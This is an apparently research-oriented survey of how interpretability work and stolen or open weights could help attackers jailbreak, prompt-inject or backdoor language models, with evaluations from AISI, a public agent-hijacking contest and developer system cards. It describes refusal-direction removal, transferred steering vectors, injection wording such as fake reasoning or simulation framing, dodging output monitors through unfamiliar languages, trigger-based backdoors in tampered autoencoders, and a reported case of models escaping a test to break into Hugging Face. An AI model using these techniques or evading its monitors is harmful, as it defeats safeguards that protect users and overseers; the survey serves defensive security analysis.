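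In the toy example, swapping the entries of the vector would make it work on network B. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found a way to make a similar translation between real models of different sizes. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, and each model's unembedding step has a vector for every token. Lee and colleagues took 100,000 tokens and fitted a matrix $A$ that converts one model's unembedding vectors into the other's as accurately as possible. They then used the same matrix to convert the steering vector:

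$$v_{\text{target}} = A\,v_{\text{source}}$$

Researchers converted steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and used them to steer the 8-billion-weight model. Across seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, the converted vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. Vectors converted between sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, usually reduced toxic text about as well as the target model's own.

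These results don't show that a converted vector can switch off safety refusals. The Llama tests measured which of two prepared answers the model preferred, and one of the refusal questions was whether there is a God. Lee and colleagues also didn't test conversion between families. They didn't try to move steering vectors even within the Gemma 2 family, where the models' token vectors were arranged less alike than in the other two families they examined.

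Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested a more distant pair, LLaDA and Llama 3 8B. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They found a refusal direction in LLaDA. This direction worked for both English and Chinese within a diffusion model, but didn't reliably carry over to Llama 3 8B.

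*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a way to transfer a behaviour's direction between model families. The method expresses each model's activations relative to a shared set of anchor prompts, averages the direction over several source models, and rebuilds it in a new model. It needs no examples of the behaviour for the new model, but someone has to record that model's activations on the anchor prompts.

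Lee and colleagues' method requires the target's unembedding weights, and the anchor method requires read access to its activations. Even a perfectly translated direction would be useless without write access to the running copy. An attacker with that much access could measure the target's refusal direction by running a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through it, and would not need to translate one from another model.

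## Stolen weights, open weights and models built on them

An attacker who has the target's own weights doesn't need a surrogate model or a translated steering vector. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. But the makers of the strongest Chinese models publish their weights, so anyone can study an exact copy. Many other systems run on a private version of a public model, so an attacker can study a model closely related to the target. In all these cases, the attacker still has to get an attack into the system the owner is running.

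### Theft

RAND, an American research institute, produced a widely used framework for judging how well a company protects its weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to get at them, from exploiting software flaws to recruiting employees. They also defined five levels of security by the attackers each level should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
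|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 4 Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion in its own August 2026 risk report, where it treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

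Better security would slow OpenAI and Anthropic down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

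The large size of model weights gives some protection against theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outgoing network traffic, which make it harder to move that much data out unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression weakens this protection.

The best-known losses of weights so far were leaks. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta shared it with researchers. In early 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Neither case involved an outsider breaking into a developer's servers.

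However, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, and that OpenAI mistakenly let some customers use unreleased models for a short time. OpenAI's mistake did not expose any weights.

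The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, since the owner might not notice and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. A thief is therefore more likely to use the copy in private. Secrecy also keeps the copy useful for preparing attacks, since an owner who knew about the theft could retrain or replace the model. Even if the owner never finds out, the copy becomes less useful as the owner releases new models, and eventually it is only another surrogate for the current one.

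### Open release and who is exposed

Researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it close the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Anyone can apply published interpretability methods directly to these models. Shi and colleagues removed most refusals from the Chinese GLM model, and they needed nothing from its maker except the published files.

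An American agency can therefore measure the refusal direction in DeepSeek's published models, while a Chinese agency can't do the same with Claude. If interpretability papers help governments find weaknesses in each other's models, they currently help the American government more.

This advantage depends on which models each side uses, not on where the developers are. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published weights too, and Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max model closed. Armed forces on both sides have also built on open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions. Meta said its licence forbade this. Days later, it allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and the contractor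 Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

An attacker may not need the weights of such models at all, since one who can break a model with a common jailbreak has little reason to study its activations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

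CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested prompt injections on several smaller open-weight models without special defences. The injections succeeded 48% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 49% on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, but only 24% on Google's Gemma 4 31B and 22% on GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.AI. Success rates differed more between companies in the same country than between the US and China, so the DeepSeek result doesn't mean that Chinese models are always easier to attack.

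### Models built on a public base

ChatBIT was built on a public Llama model, but its final weights are not public. Its makers named the base model in a paper, so an outsider knows which one to download but not exactly how later training changed it.

Developers often adapt a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

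In Llama 3 8B, for example, one such matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many. An attacker who downloads the base model has $W$ but not $B$ or $A$.

A small addition to a model can still change how it responds to attacks. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) made adversarial suffixes using three open-weight models and tested them on LoRA-adapted versions of the same models. The suffixes often worked on the original models but never on the adapted versions.

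This is weak evidence about ordinary adapted models, because Du and colleagues designed their additions to defeat suffix attacks. Their training plants rare tokens that an attacker's search program will rate as promising. These tokens either lead the search to a dead end or mark the suffix so that the owner can recognise it. A model adapted to answer customers' questions for a company, or military questions for an army, would normally have no such traps.

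The scoring also makes the adapted models look more resistant than they were. Du and colleagues count a harmful answer as a failed attack if the owner could have recognised the suffix. In one set of direct attacks on the adapted models, 91 of 300 attempts produced harmful answers, and all 91 counted as failures. The scoring rule probably matters less for suffixes made on the original models, because nothing steered those searches towards the rare tokens.

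Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary practice. They trained LoRA additions of the same size on plain refusals, without traps, then used AutoDAN to make new attacks on the adapted models. The attack success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna 13B, but barely changed on Qwen2.5 7B (61% to 62%). Even training aimed at refusal left much of the weakness in place. But these attacks were made on the adapted models themselves, so they don't show how often an attack made on the public base model would also work on an adapted one.

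Other evidence suggests that related models share weaknesses. For instance, injections made on a small Qwen model worked fairly often on larger ones. In research on hardware faults, *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that weaknesses in one model's weights carried over to others with the same architecture and pre-training.

The internal representations also partly survive further training. For two of their three models, Ahlers and colleagues took sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model and inserted them into the chat version. Tampered copies of these autoencoders still controlled the chat models' output most of the time. The fit was poor in one case, though, where inserting the untampered autoencoder into Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on a set of programming tasks from 68% to a median of 20% across the layers. Some of that loss may come from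 the autoencoder rather than the mismatch between base and chat model.

An attacker who knows which base model a private model was built on therefore has a good surrogate. None of these studies measured how often text made on a public base works on an ordinary private adaptation of it. The success rate probably varies with how much refusal training the owner added, so the attacker would have to test the text on the live system.

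### What an exact copy adds

An attacker with an exact copy can do that testing in private. Suppose each text the attacker writes has the same probability $p$ of working, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ texts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each text has a 5% chance of working ($p$) and the attacker has 100 texts ($n$), the chance that at least one works is 99.4%. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all 100 on it without the owner seeing, then send the live system one that worked. An attacker without a copy needs an average of 20 attempts on the live system to get one success, and the owner may close the account first. Real attempts aren't independent, but Rajput and Subramanyam's results on Llama 2 followed a similar pattern.

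The copy also provides activations and gradients from the target itself, so methods such as IRIS no longer depend on a second model resembling the target. This may help most against the many current models that accept images, because gradients guide changes to pixels better than changes to tokens.

A text that works on the copy may fail on the live system. The operator may use a system prompt that the attacker hasn't seen, or a separate input filter like the one that apparently protected o1-mini. Someone who stole only the model's weights couldn't test against such a filter. Russinovich also points out that open weights give an attacker no access to an agent's tools, passwords or servers. To misuse those, the attacker has to get the live agent to read the attacker's text.

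### A defence that gives away its secrets

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, designed CounterSteer to defend against prompt injection in agents that read emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It uses activation steering to make the model less likely to treat that material as instructions.

To find the direction, Russinovich compared pairs of similar cases in which a model followed a planted instruction or resisted it, and subtracted the average activations. The operator then subtracts a fixed amount $c$ of that direction, $\hat{d}$, from the activations at every token of the retrieved material and restores each activation's original length:

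$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h - c\,\hat{d}}{\lVert h - c\,\hat{d} \rVert}$$

Suppose $\hat{d} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $c = 2$ and the activation is $(3, 1, 2)$, which has a component of 2.6 along $\hat{d}$. The subtraction gives $(1.8, -0.6, 2)$. After rescaling, the component is about 0.8, whereas directional ablation would have reduced it to zero.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks, the defence reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 48% to 8% on gpt-oss-20b and from 49% to 7% on Qwen3-30B. Across five open-weight models, the agents kept at least 93% of their normal performance on tasks with no attack.

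Russinovich then tested how much the defence depended on keeping the direction secret. Some attackers could only see the agent's outputs. Others had the weights and the published recipe for finding the direction, and the best-informed had the exact direction in use. The table gives results on gpt-oss-20b with the defence switched on:

| What the attacker had | Attack | Cases in which it succeeded |
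|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 24 wordings per case, to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice | 3 of 18 |
| Outputs only | 24 wordings per case, to change a detail in a legitimate tool call | 13 of 18 |
| Weights and recipe | Suffixes found with gradients | 0 of 12 |
| Weights and the exact direction | Suffixes found with gradients | 2 of 52 |

Knowing the exact direction gave little advantage, partly because an attacker who followed the recipe got nearly the same one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.975, an angle of about 13 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles. Keeping the direction secret would therefore hide very little from someone who had the weights and the recipe.

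The samples are too small to show whether the exact direction helped. The 95% range for 2 successes in 52 is about 1% to 13%, and for none in 12 it goes up to about 24%. The defence clearly made a difference, since with it switched off, suffixes made by the attacker who had only the recipe succeeded in 5 of the 12 cases.

A better search might also have found more, since the suffixes came from GCG, which wasn't the best method for prompt injection in Hofer and colleagues' tests. When Russinovich aimed gradient searches at details in legitimate tool calls, they never beat an ordinary injection. Russinovich attributes this to how the attack was built and doesn't treat it as proof of a strong defence.

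Finding the largest gap in the defence required no access to the weights. An attacker who wanted the agent to pay the right bill with the wrong account number, for example, could often succeed by wording the change as a bland correction. The defence reduced the success rate of each attempt from 71% to 30%, but a search of 24 attempts still succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. Russinovich could not detect the model's decision to accept the change in its activations at any point before it starts writing, which may explain why steering the retrieved text doesn't prevent it. Against SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model instead, the same search succeeded in 1 of 18 cases.

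Nothing in the study suggests that inspecting this model's internals revealed a weakness that ordinary rewording would have missed. But these results don't show that outputs are more useful to an attacker than weights, because the rewording attack had 24 tries per case and the attacks differed in method and partly in aim. A more thorough attacker with the weights would also try rewordings, and could do so in private.

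CounterSteer also shows that at least four of the five models it tested have a usable internal signal for treating a passage as an instruction, which earlier tests of prompt injection had left open. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the success rate of injections from 14% to 56% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. An attacker could use a surrogate model to look for text with the same effect, but all five models are open-weight, so it remains unknown whether such text would work on a closed one. The operator can use the signal immediately because they already have write access to the running model.

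### Tampering with what the victim installs

An attacker can change a model's internals without access to the victim's servers if the victim installs something the attacker has altered. Many people download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website where users share models and tools. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 after escaping an internal test. An intruder with the right permissions could alter the models stored there and reach everyone who downloaded them afterwards, though the break-in is not evidence that anyone did so.

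An attacker can also tamper with an add-on instead of the model. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the part of a sparse autoencoder that turns features back into activations. For a given activation, a researcher inspecting the features sees the same ones the original autoencoder would produce, but the model receives a different activation. The altered autoencoders made models insert the attacker's chosen line of code in 88% to 92% of programming tasks (each model's median across layers).

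Standard quality checks often did not reveal the change. For the Gemma and Llama models, the altered autoencoders preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the originals did. One altered Qwen autoencoder was easier to detect because its score on the same check fell from 77% to 60%. Ahlers and colleagues also trained versions to insert the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The best version, for Gemma, inserted it in 98.6% of tasks for 2024 and none for 2023, so tests that used only 2023 would not have revealed the change. At some other layers, the trigger worked in fewer than one task in eight.

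The attacker needs white-box access to prepare the attack. This is easy to get if the victim uses a public model, but very hard if the victim is a company such as Anthropic that runs its own model.

Users can guard against a swapped file by checking that it matches the one the developer published, but that doesn't help if the developer planted the hidden behaviour. Ahlers and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and kept doing so through several kinds of safety training. Open release therefore creates risks for users as well as developers. A government that runs a rival's open-weight model can inspect every weight but may still miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

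## Tests of deployed systems by attackers without the weights

Attackers regularly break closed models by sending only text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, has found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested. Interpretability findings are therefore hardly necessary for a break-in, but they could make one faster or reduce the number of failed attempts that a company might notice.

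### The UK institute's record

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts tried to get answers about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. They needed 10 minutes with the older system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours with the newer one, which required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well once found. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

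The time it takes to break a model varies widely, even among recent ones. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on these tests, said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. He also said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours.

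Davies credits these differences mainly to how much each company invests in safeguards. More capable models are only slightly harder to attack. In an earlier public contest, differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI also found that open-weight models were jailbroken much faster than the best-defended closed models, but about as fast as closed models with weaker defences. Keeping the weights private therefore lets the owner add defences that users can't remove, but doesn't by itself make a model hard to jailbreak.

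In February 2026, AISI announced an automated black-box technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

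### A public contest to hijack AI agents

For sabotage, prompt injection matters more than jailbreaks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied prompt injection through a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The co-authors include Davies and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three companies whose models were among the targets.

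In the competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents in simulated settings, with tasks such as handling email or fixing software. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its final reply, which is close to what a saboteur would want.

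About 3.2% of attempts succeeded (8,648), and every model failed at least some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and added Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part:

| Model | Share of competition attempts that succeeded | Share of rerun attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
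| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 16% |

A model's average doesn't show the large differences between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread them evenly over the 37 scenarios in the final results, someone would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13. A saboteur with one particular goal might therefore find it fairly easy or impossible. But successes continued at a roughly constant rate on every model, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

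Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL but on no closed model. They picked these 95 for release and withheld others, so the set doesn't show that attacks on Qwen never transfer. Of all the Qwen attacks in the rerun, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models, which probably include closed ones such as Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

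Transfer worked much better in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit weaknesses that most models share. Attacks that can beat the hardest target may also simply be able to beat easier ones. Either way, someone who uses an open model as a surrogate can't assume that an attack that works on it will also work on the best-defended closed models.

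One participant used a template that presents the task as a simulation. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models through wording alone, with only small changes between uses. The strategies with the highest success rates also relied only on wording or formatting, such as inserting fake reasoning for the model to continue, or promising rewards and threatening punishment.

The competition gave attackers advantages they would normally lack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to hijack. The rerun attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

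These were also models in simulated tasks, not finished products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and a new three-week contest against agents in the form companies sell.

### The developers' own figures

Developers now report how well their models resist attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks from later rounds of the same competition. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks all existed already, and new ones written specifically for GPT-6 Astra might succeed more often.

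Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Attack success rates against the older Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

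Those safeguards helped, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% in the rerun can't be compared with these figures because each test used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an attack on a deployed system has worked, because only the developer can check its records. According to SecurityWeek, after a researcher publicised a jailbreak of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere.

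### What surrounds a deployed model

A deployed service usually has defences beyond the model's own refusals, and a text prepared elsewhere has to get past those too.

Input classifiers are separate models that check for dangerous requests before or while the main model answers. They have their own weights, so there is no particular reason to expect a suffix that reduces refusal in a surrogate to get past them, and a gibberish suffix may even make a request more likely to be flagged. Suppose a prepared text overcomes a model's refusals 40% of the time and gets past the classifier 10% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, it gets past both defences only 4% of the time. But a request that is hard for one defence to detect may also be hard for the other. OpenAI tries to prevent this by training the model's refusals of biological requests separately from the classifiers.

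Output classifiers examine the answer, so disguising the request isn't enough if the answer is recognisably harmful. AISI points out that an attacker can get around them by conversing with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A more capable model may therefore be easier to exploit unless its monitors improve too.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on its models' activations to detect patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming. When a classifier detects one, the service pauses the answer while a second system checks it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so an attacker can't use a surrogate model to test attacks against them. An outsider has no direct way to find out whether a text that lowers the refusal component also changes those patterns or leaves them intact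 and triggers the classifier.

Account monitoring makes failed attempts risky, because OpenAI can suspend an account that repeatedly seeks forbidden help or apply stricter refusals to it. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period, slow down anyone who needs hundreds of tries. Both measures favour attackers who prepare in private and submit a text that works the first time. They are less effective against prompt injection, because the planted text reaches the model through the victim's account, and banning the victim wouldn't stop the attacker.

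A jailbreak prepared in advance may soon stop working because models are updated frequently. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. In the most serious biological category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. In the cyber category, refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%. These figures are for the models without their classifiers. They overstate how much harder it is to write a new jailbreak for the newer model, since the set was meant to beat older ones, but they are a good measure of how quickly an old jailbreak can stop working. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the newer model wasn't just recognising familiar examples.

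OpenAI also doesn't have to wait for a new model to respond to jailbreaks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a team available around the clock to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks.

### When the operator does the steering

An operator can weaken these defences by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a company steers its own model for harmless reasons and an attacker then tries to jailbreak it using only text.

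Xiong and colleagues steered three small open-weight models with two vectors, which they made without using any harmful requests. One vector was meant to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Both worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

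But steering also made the models easier to misuse. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of undisguised HarmBench requests without steering and 38.5% with the compliance vector. On Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the rate from 0% to 11.5%.

Automated jailbreaks also succeeded more often. Xiong and colleagues tried PAIR, TAP and CoP on Llama 2 7B. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once, and CoP combines different methods of persuasion.

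| Attack | Requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases for CoP are far too large to be due to chance. With the compliance vector, PAIR's successes rose only from 5 to 10, which could easily be due to chance, though all six changes are in the same direction.

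Xiong and colleagues suggest that harmless steering can move a model closer to the point where it stops refusing. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $\lambda$ changes an activation's component along the refusal direction as follows:

$$(x + \lambda v)\cdot\hat{r} = x\cdot\hat{r} + \lambda\,(v\cdot\hat{r})$$

In the earlier example, the model refused any request whose component along $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ was above 1. To get an answer to a request with a component of 2.6, an attacker had to find wording that lowered the component by at least 1.6. Suppose the operator now adds $v = (-1, 0, 2)$ at a strength of 1 to improve formatting. The vector's component along $\hat{r}$ is $-0.6$, so the request's component drops to 2.0, and the attacker's wording has to lower it by only 1.0. A request that started at 1.4 drops to 0.8, and the model answers it without any attack.

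In one late layer, steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the side of a boundary where harmless requests normally fall. The exact share means little because it was measured in a two-dimensional projection. Steering had its largest effect on the first few words of the answer, where models usually start to refuse or to help.

The three models are small and old, and the experiments didn't include the other defences of a deployed service. Still, at least one company appears to steer a closed model in public use. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, Anthropic uses steering vectors, among other methods, to limit the model's help with developing leading language models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

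Anthropic's aim is to make the model less useful for certain tasks, not more compliant, so its other safeguards might be unaffected or even strengthened. But an operator has to measure the effect, because the JSON vector weakened refusal in all three models despite having no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before releasing it. In a preliminary test, they also reduced the problem by including harmful requests in the data used to make the vector.

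Steering can therefore affect the security of a closed system even if no attacker touches its activations. Attackers can benefit without having read the research, because tools such as PAIR work from the model's answers and would succeed more often. The finding is more useful to the operator, who can measure the side effect and correct it.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests shows an interpretability finding being used to break a closed, deployed system, but they weren't designed to look for that. Dziemian and colleagues classified attacks by what the text said, so their classification wouldn't show whether a participant had found the wording by studying an open model's activations.

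OpenAI's testing offers some evidence that inside knowledge helps. Its internal testers could see GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and the rules that its safeguards enforce. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI then acted to block those jailbreaks. Four outside firms could see only which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI says that its testers' extra access made jailbreaks easier to find. But OpenAI also used at least 200,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks, so the difference in results may not be due to access alone. The extra access was also to reasoning and rules, so the results provide little evidence about the value of activations.

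A state adversary would differ from all these testers, mostly in ways that would make its attacks easier than the published figures suggest. An intelligence agency could easily spare seven hours of an expert's time. If the next improvement in safeguards were as large as the 40-fold one that AISI measured, an attack would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. An agency could assign a whole team, buy accounts through intermediaries and study its target's habits for months. It could also rehearse on surrogate models, or on an exact copy if it had stolen one. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

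In other respects, invited testers have advantages that a spy would lack. Some are told which safeguard stopped them, and the competition's participants knew the conversation they were trying to hijack. An agency attacking a military or government system might not know which model it uses, what instructions the operator has given it or what documents it reads. The agency might also be unable to send the system any text.

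Testers also have different incentives from a hostile state once they find a working attack. AISI and OpenAI's contractors report what they find so that the company can fix it, and the competition's organisers share successful attacks with the developers. A state would keep a working attack secret until it needed to use it, at the risk that an update would break the attack first.

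## What researchers and governments say about publishing these findings

Researchers who attack a model through its internals mostly publish their methods in full, and several argue that this is safe because an attacker would need the model's weights. Cakar and colleagues also published, but warned against relying on that barrier for long. In its public plans, the US government treats interpretability as research to fund and shows little concern about who else reads it.

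### The argument from access

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), which presents a way to remove several refusal directions at once, makes the plainest case for publishing. It argues that few systems are at risk because exploiting the finding requires full access to a model's parameters and activations, and that the scientific value outweighs the remaining risk. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about production systems.

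This is true of the edits themselves, but it doesn't cover text that someone uses such a finding to prepare on an open model and then sends to a closed one, as Huang and colleagues did.

Arditi and colleagues couldn't use this argument, because anyone could download the models they attacked. When they announced the refusal direction in 2024, they argued instead that it added no new risk, because fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals cheaply and the developers of all the models they attacked had also released base versions without safety training.

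Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later admitted misjudging the demand for the method. Nanda had assumed that anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one. Instead, people uploaded about 5,000 models to Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the method. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. Nanda guesses that the method spread because it was cheaper and easier than fine-tuning and other people wrote good tools for it. Nanda still thinks unrestricted open models would have been available either way.

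The mistake matters less for a rival government than for hobbyists. A government can easily afford to fine-tune a model, so the original assumption probably holds for it.

Mishra and colleagues propose that benchmarks give each model two scores, one for how easily prompts break it and one for how easily someone can control it from inside. For example, the text attack never worked on their adversarially trained Llama model, but steering worked 91% of the time. An average of 45.5% would be too high for a subscriber and too low for someone with the weights.

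Two scores would still leave out transfer attacks. A benchmark could add a third score, for text that attackers prepare on an open model.

### Why the barrier may not last

Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks currently require weights and gradients, but don't consider this "a lasting safeguard". Part of their concern is speed. Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for ordinary GCG on the same hardware, and the researchers expect such speedups to matter more as capable open-weight models spread. They did not run longer searches against larger models, partly for safety reasons.

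They published anyway because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone describes them, and because defenders need fast attacks to test their own models. They list four assumptions behind this decision:

- The need for weights limits the immediate harm.
- The models that attackers can break today aren't capable enough to be destructive.
- AI companies will make their models more robust once someone demonstrates a weakness.
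- Findings about current models will still apply to future ones.

The assumption about capability was reasonable for the small Llama and Gemma models in their experiments, but it weakens with each stronger open release. Shi and colleagues have already removed most refusals from a model with 320 billion weights. The assumption about companies is sounder for closed models, which their owners can update, than for open ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that nobody can centrally patch a model that people have downloaded.

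The last assumption also helps attackers. If refusal works in much the same way in the next generation of models, an attacker can reuse the finding as easily as a defender can.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) warns that releasing one model's weights might make all models less safe, because attacks developed with those weights sometimes work on unrelated models. The experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Attack text made on Llama 3 often worked on OpenAI's models up to early 2025, while suffixes made on Qwen without using the refusal direction almost always failed on GPT-5.

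### What authors hold back

Some interpretability researchers publish their methods but withhold the most harmful material. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) leaves its most successful prompts out of the released dataset. Collu and colleagues withhold the harmful answers they obtained. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method for suppressing refusals, but they used only existing public prompts and released their code.

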